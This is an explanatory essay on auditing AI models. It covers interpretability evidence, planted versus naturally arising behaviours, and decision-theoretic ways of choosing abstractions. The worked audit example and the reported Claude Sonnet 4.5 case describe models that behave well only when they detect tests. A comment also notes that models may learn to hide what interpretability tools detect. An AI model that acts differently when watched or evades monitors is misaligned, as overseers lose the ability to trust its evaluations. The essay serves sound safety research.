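Reports with quotations and notes cited 3.87 pieces of evidence on average, and those with internal evidence cited 10.13. To test whether the extra citations were meaningful, Yoo also supplied internal evidence from a different passage, and the reports still cited 9.65 pieces. The writer cited about 93% of the available sparse autoencoder entries when they came from the correct passage and about 96% when they came from a different one.

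Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong passage, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. The writer could get the policy right by reading the passage and then cite irrelevant evidence for it, so a reader who checked only the conclusions would have found little wrong with most of these reports. Only 3 of the 39 warned that their evidence was weak.

Yoo separately tested which activations affected Gemma's answers by copying activations from a run on intact text into a run on corrupted text. In one of two small tasks, copying the activations at the last position of the prompt recovered 20% of the correct answer's lead when done in layer 7 and 14% in layer 8. That effect disappeared when the prompt was reworded, and the other task showed no clear effect. The causal evidence was therefore much narrower than the labels the reports cited freely.

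The internal evidence had little chance of improving the reports' conclusions, because it was a garbling of the passage the reports were about. In an audit of Gemma itself, the same readings could be valuable. Yoo's study doesn't bear directly on either kind of abstraction, but auditors who use either kind could swap evidence in the same way as a check. If a report reads just as well with another model's internal evidence, its author probably didn't use the evidence.

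### Planted and natural behaviours

A tool that finds planted behaviours may fail on behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model further on data about that one subject, which can leave obvious traces. To test how much this matters, Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to show three harmless behaviours: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

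The resulting 61 models behaved alike, but for most combinations of habit and tool, the habit was substantially easier to detect in some models than in others. No training method gave consistent results across habits, tools and types of model. The habit was often harder to detect with internal tools when the researchers blended it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real faults arise. It was usually much harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

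An error rate measured on planted models may therefore be too low. In the example audit, the probe becomes worthless if the share of C and D that it flags drops from 90% to 70%. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for making planted behaviours more realistic, and reports that models' scores on these criteria correlate with their audit results. The evidence is only correlational, and researchers could satisfy the criteria without making their models realistic.

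Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours that models already had instead of planting them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. After an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many edits of this kind, including some that had little effect. They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better when it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The result held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies.

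The readings usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. An AI judge found an explicit causal statement in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Planted behaviours are easier to detect because they often appear in the activations as a topic that isn't in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so its presence in the activations isn't suspicious.

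Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, because either would have come close to running the experiment it had to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against basing causal claims on tools that only read activations, but not against interventions such as those used to test a causal abstraction. It also covers only behaviours whose causes can be revealed by changing the prompt. Auditors most need internal tools where changing the prompt can't reveal the cause, for instance to find out whether a model has detected that it is being tested when its output never mentions it.

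### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compares a complete abstraction with a decision-relevant one. AuditBench and Pando compare tools, Guo and colleagues assess the value of one set of features for one question, and Yoo compares ways of presenting evidence. The survey by Barez and colleagues discusses pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

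Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by having two teams study the same model for the same number of hours. One team would build a complete abstraction, and the other would build a variable for a stated decision. The researchers would then score both teams' recommendations by expected utility, first for that decision and then for one that neither team had expected.

Pando's models would suit such a test because their rules are known. Suppose a model breaks a policy only when oversight is low and either logging is off or the request's risk score is above 70. If the developer plans to use the model only under high oversight, the second team only has to find that the model obeys the policy under those conditions, and can ignore logging and risk. If the developer later wants to reduce oversight, the first team can recommend keeping logging on and blocking requests with scores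 above 70, but the second team would have to reopen its investigation. The researchers could record both teams' hours to measure how much time the second team saved by ignoring logging and risk, and how much it lost when the decision changed.

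## Choosing the range of decisions an abstraction should serve

A decision-relevant abstraction can serve one decision, and a complete abstraction serves every decision whose utilities depend on the listed outcomes. An auditor can also build a variable for two decisions or ten, so the two approaches are the ends of a scale.

### From one decision to all of them

If two states give an outcome different probabilities, somebody's best action could depend on the difference, however small it is. In Kinney and Watson's smoking example, 2.6% of people who smoke Marlboro die before 50, against 2.4% of those who smoke another brand. A smoker who can quit doesn't need to know the difference, but an insurer whose policy breaks even at 2.5% would refuse Marlboro smokers and sell to the other group.

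Suppose each listed outcome has the same probability in two states, whatever anyone does. Each action has the same expected utility in both states, so merging them can't harm any decision about those outcomes. As an auditor adds decisions to the list, the grouping needed for those decisions becomes finer until it matches the causal rule's grouping.

Blackwell's theorem, which the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, covers signals of any kind. One signal is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Someone who has the first signal can produce any garbling of it and act on that, so the first is worth at least as much. If the second signal is not a garbling of the first, it is worth more in some decision problem.

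One grouping of states is a garbling of another if merging groups in the second produces the first. If the first instead separates two states that the second merges, it is worth more to anyone who has to bet on which of those two states is true.

Imperfect probes can be compared by checking whether an auditor with one could imitate the other. One probe valued earlier flags 90% of models with mechanism C or D and 10% of the rest, and a worse one flags 70% and 10%. An auditor with the first can imitate the second by randomly keeping 77.5% of its flags and flagging a random 2.5% of the models it passed. The worse probe is therefore never worth more, whatever the utilities. A third probe flags 98% and 30%. To imitate it, the auditor would have to flag 21.5% of the models the first probe passed and 106.5% of those it flagged, which is impossible. The third probe can't be used to imitate the first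 either, so the first is worth more for some decisions and the third for others.

### A variable for two uses

In the example audit, the best actions depend on whether customers' requests still contain the surface cue.

| Mechanism | Current use | Use without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| A: represents the rule | release | release |
| B: reacts to a surface cue | release | restrict |
| C: obeys only in apparent tests | restrict | restrict |
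| D: drops the rule in long tasks | withhold | withhold |

The current use needs the groups {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and the use without the cue needs {A}, {B, C} and {D}. A variable that serves both uses can merge two mechanisms only if both groupings merge them. The first grouping merges only A and B, and the second merges only B and C, so the variable has to distinguish all four mechanisms.

| Grouping | Expected utility, current use | Expected utility, use without the cue |
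|---|---|---|
| No distinction | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| {A, B}, {C}, {D} | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| {A}, {B, C}, {D} | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| All four separate | 7.7 | 5.6 |

Neither three-way grouping is a garbling of the other, and each is better for one use. If the auditor could report only three values, the choice would depend on how likely the change is. If its probability were above about 23%, merging B with C would be better than merging A with B, because it loses 0.6 points in the current use but gains 2 in the other.

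Adding a decision doesn't always add a group. If the developer also has to decide whether to allow long tasks, that decision depends only on whether the mechanism is D, which every grouping in the table except the first already shows. But ten yes-or-no decisions that each divide the states differently could require up to 1,024 groups.

### What adapting to every change requires

The combined variable covers one change that somebody foresaw. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent's regret stays low across a very wide range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

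The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. In an invented example, an agent bets on whether a light is on, without seeing it, and wins 1 point for being right. Turning on the switch lights it with probability q, which only the agent knows. An observer announces that somebody will hold the light off with probability m and otherwise turn on the switch. The light will be on with probability (1 − m) × q, so the best bet changes from "on" to "off" when this probability falls below 0.5. If an optimal agent changes its bet at m = 0.375, then q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

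An observer learns less from an agent that isn't optimal. With a permitted regret of 0.04 points, the same agent could change its bet at m = 0.35, in which case the observer would estimate q as 0.77. Richens and Everitt show that for small regrets the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

They also prove the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can find the best action after any such change, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. With an approximate model, the regret grows in proportion to the model's error. This result is the best theoretical reason to build a complete abstraction, because a complete abstraction can serve decisions that nobody has listed yet.

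The first result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence the environment variables that affect its utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that some change would alter it.
- Regret stays low under all local interventions on the environment variables and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value.
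- The agent is told which change has happened. Adapting to an unannounced change is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
- The environment variables include all common causes, and each has a finite number of values.

Even then, the result holds only for almost all environments. One exception is a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility never has to respond to such a variable, so its choices don't reveal it. But an auditor who has set a limit on the worst loss would need to know about that variable.

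If the auditor is the agent, the environment is the audited model and its use. The first assumption holds in the example audit because training fixed the mechanism before the auditor made a recommendation. It fails if the developer trains the next version to pass the auditor's probe, or if customers change their requests once the release is restricted. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but haven't proved that it does.

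An auditor's task is much narrower than achieving low regret under every local intervention. An auditor who has to cover two uses needs the best action in two conditions, and the four-valued variable provides it without a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle a smaller range of changes has still learned some causal knowledge, but less. At the other extreme, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn how its actions change the state of its environment. An auditor who makes a single recommendation with no follow-up is in a similar position.

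The theorem also recovers only the variables that influence utility. The faint trace that training left in a model with mechanism C doesn't affect the output, so even an auditor who could handle every change wouldn't need to include it in a causal model. The proof is about the information in an agent's choices, so it doesn't show which activations carry a variable or how to find them.

### When the utilities are unsettled

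Guo and colleagues compare signals at every possible threshold, using a V-shaped scoring rule to calculate a signal's value at each one. This comparison can help when the auditor doesn't know how the people involved weigh the outcomes.

Let p be the probability of C or D, and let μ be the threshold. If μ is at most one half, the best expected score at p is

½ + |p − μ| / (2(1 − μ)).

The graph of this score against p is a V with its point at μ, where the decision-maker is indifferent between two actions. The score rises as p moves away from μ, because the right action becomes clearer. For thresholds above one half, μ replaces 1 − μ in the denominator. The value of a signal is its average score over its possible readings, minus the score at the original probability (20% in the example audit).

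| Threshold | Value of 90%/10% probe | Value of 98%/30% probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| 40% | 0.127 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0 |

The two probes are equally valuable at a threshold of about 9.1%. The second probe is better at lower thresholds because it misses fewer dangerous models, and the first is better at higher thresholds because it raises fewer false alarms.

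These scoring rules cover every decision about a two-valued state. In any such decision, the best attainable expected utility is a straight line in p that bends wherever a different action becomes best. Adding a V can produce each bend, so the curve is a sum of Vs and a straight line, and no signal can change the average of a straight line. So if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much in every decision, and by Blackwell's theorem the other signal is a garbling of it.

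When neither probe is better at every threshold, a worst-case analysis favours the one with the higher minimum over the thresholds that the parties might have. Between 5% and 20%, the minimum is 0.018 for the first probe and 0.025 for the second, so the second is preferred. Between 10% and 40%, the first is preferred because its minimum is 0.060, compared with 0.036 for the second. The auditor still has to judge which range of thresholds to use, but doesn't have to specify an exact utility for every outcome.

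The scores also don't measure the stakes. Every rule uses a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.05 may be a minor inconvenience to one party and a serious harm to another. When the auditor has to distinguish all four mechanisms, a single threshold can no longer describe the decision. The auditor can then check whether one signal is a garbling of the other, or repeat the calculation with each party's utility table.

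### A procedure for one audit

An auditor can choose a point on the scale with the following steps:

1. List the decisions the audit must support, including who makes each one, the available actions and the conditions of use.
2. For each decision, group the states that have the same best action.
3. Combine the groupings, so that two states stay together only if every grouping merges them.
4. Compare the value of each extra distinction with the work of making it.
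5. Test the variable most thoroughly where a mistake would lose the most.
6. Record what was merged and the assumption that justified it.
7. Name the events that would reopen the audit.

In the example audit, the first three steps separate all four mechanisms, but the fourth can still merge some of them again. Separating A from B adds 2 points if the cue disappears and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4 points if the cue has a 20% chance of disappearing. Removing the cue in a test takes 1 hour in the invented timings used earlier. If an hour of work counts as 0.05 points, the test is worth running when the chance that the cue disappears is above 2.5%.

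The auditor might also wait to run the test until the change happens. If the test would still take only an hour then, waiting is better, because the auditor may never need the result. But a later auditor may first have to negotiate access while the product is already in use. If that would lose 1 point, running the test now is better whenever the chance of the change is above 5%.

For the fifth step, the auditor can multiply the probability of each mechanism by the loss from mistaking it for A and releasing the model. The result is 0.15 × 42 = 6.3 for C and 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 for D. Mistaking B for A matters only if the cue disappears, which has a 20% chance of happening, so the result for B is 0.30 × 0.20 × 51 = 3.1. The opposite mistake, treating A as B, loses nothing in the current use and 4 points in the other. Because C has the largest expected loss, the most thorough tests should look for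 it, even though releasing a model with D does more harm.

An auditor may not have enough models to test thoroughly. To keep the expected loss from missed cases of C below 0.1 points, the auditor would have to miss fewer than 1.6% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence would require detecting C in every one of about 190 models known to have it. AuditBench has only 56 models, covering 14 behaviours. An auditor who can't show that the error rate is low enough should report the rate that the tests support and use it to recalculate the best action.

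Even a variable that separates all four mechanisms merges the different cues within mechanism B, which covers every surface cue a model might react to, including a standard phrase, a page layout or the order of the instructions. The auditor can treat them as one cue if every request uses the same template. The record should include this assumption, because it would fail if a customer kept the phrase but changed the layout.

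The events that reopen the audit depend on what the auditor found. For a model with B, one such event is the share of requests without the cue rising above about 4%, the point at which restriction becomes the better action. For a model with A, the share doesn't matter, so separating A from B also leaves the developer with less to monitor. Some events apply to any finding:

- The developer retrains or edits the model.
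- Customers start using it for longer tasks than the auditor tested.
- A new action becomes available, such as retraining the model to install a different mechanism.
- Someone with different utilities starts to rely on the report.
- The model fails in a way that none of the four mechanisms explains.

### The dispute over research priorities

Interpretability researchers disagree about a similar choice on a larger scale. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. A month later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for more work on reverse-engineering AI systems and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

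In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the DeepMind team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend measuring progress by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. They also recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

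The team's best argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 improving. It judged them mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a network's activations, but couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do. The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

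They also describe a case that resembles mechanism C. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers understood little of the model's mechanism, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which would confound the result, but they doubt that this explains it.

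Days later, Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compared testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. He likened mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Such understanding matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be scheming.

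Gao's other main argument is that someone who knows why a safety method works can predict which changes will break it, while someone who only knows that it works may have no warning. In the example audit, this is the difference between knowing that a model passes and knowing that it passes because of a cue. Since future systems may differ greatly from current ones, Gao wants knowledge that carries over to them.

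In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports that his team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, and hasn't yet shown that the method can explain existing ones. Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He sees this as room for measurable progress, though it also means no auditor can use a complete explanation of a large model today.

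A reader's comment under Gao's post questions whether the goal is attainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate the answer. The commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable. Another comment makes a stronger case for Gao's side, arguing that using interpretability tools to correct models gives the models an incentive to hide what the tools detect, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

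Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about how proxy tasks affect a field over time. yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric. Researchers who study internals are compared with people who only use prompts, even though studying internals takes extra work. A project that reveals how a model works may therefore be abandoned because a good prompt outperforms it. A comment on the DeepMind post adds that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world.

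Nanda and colleagues accept some of this. They say that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and call reverse-engineering "one bet among several". They warn that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception, so researchers should change a proxy task once it stops tracking the goal. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance by requiring a researcher to predict the result of an intervention. That answers yogesh's objection only if researchers choose such tasks, and a team under pressure to reduce a failure rate may not.

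Hullman objects that neither "pragmatic" nor "concrete" defines a task precisely. If auditors detect toxic training data no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation may be poor, the task may have been too easy, or the auditors may have been trying to maximise a different score from the one the researchers used. She wants researchers to state the whole decision problem, including the scoring rule. They can then calculate the best possible result before testing anyone, and skip tasks where the explanation could hardly help.

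The same framework can measure understanding. For any scoring rule for actions, there is an equivalent one for stated probabilities that rewards honest answers. Researchers can therefore ask auditors how likely a model is to have mechanism C, as well as whether they would release the model. Comparing the answers shows whether an auditor failed to learn from the evidence or learned from it and then chose badly. Hullman acknowledges that somebody still has to choose which decision problem to study, and stating a problem formally doesn't settle whether the field should favour problems it can state now.

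As a compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the effects of interventions. Each assistant has to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. With enough data, it might learn the whole network while answering practical questions. An auditor relying on it would still have to check whether its answers were true, since it is also a neural network.

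Most of this dispute is about how researchers should spend the next several years. The DeepMind team is advising the next researcher choosing what to work on, and it gives extra weight to work that becomes useful within two to five years because advanced AI might arrive that soon. Gao is making a long-term bet that he admits may fail. Someone who expects advanced AI later, or expects it to differ more from current models, could reasonably put more money into reverse-engineering.

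An auditor with a release decision in three weeks can't use tools that don't exist yet, and doesn't have to predict which research programme will succeed. The DeepMind team's experience is still a reason to try a probe or a reworded prompt before a more elaborate method. When the developer expects to change how people use a model, Gao's argument is a reason to find out why it passes.
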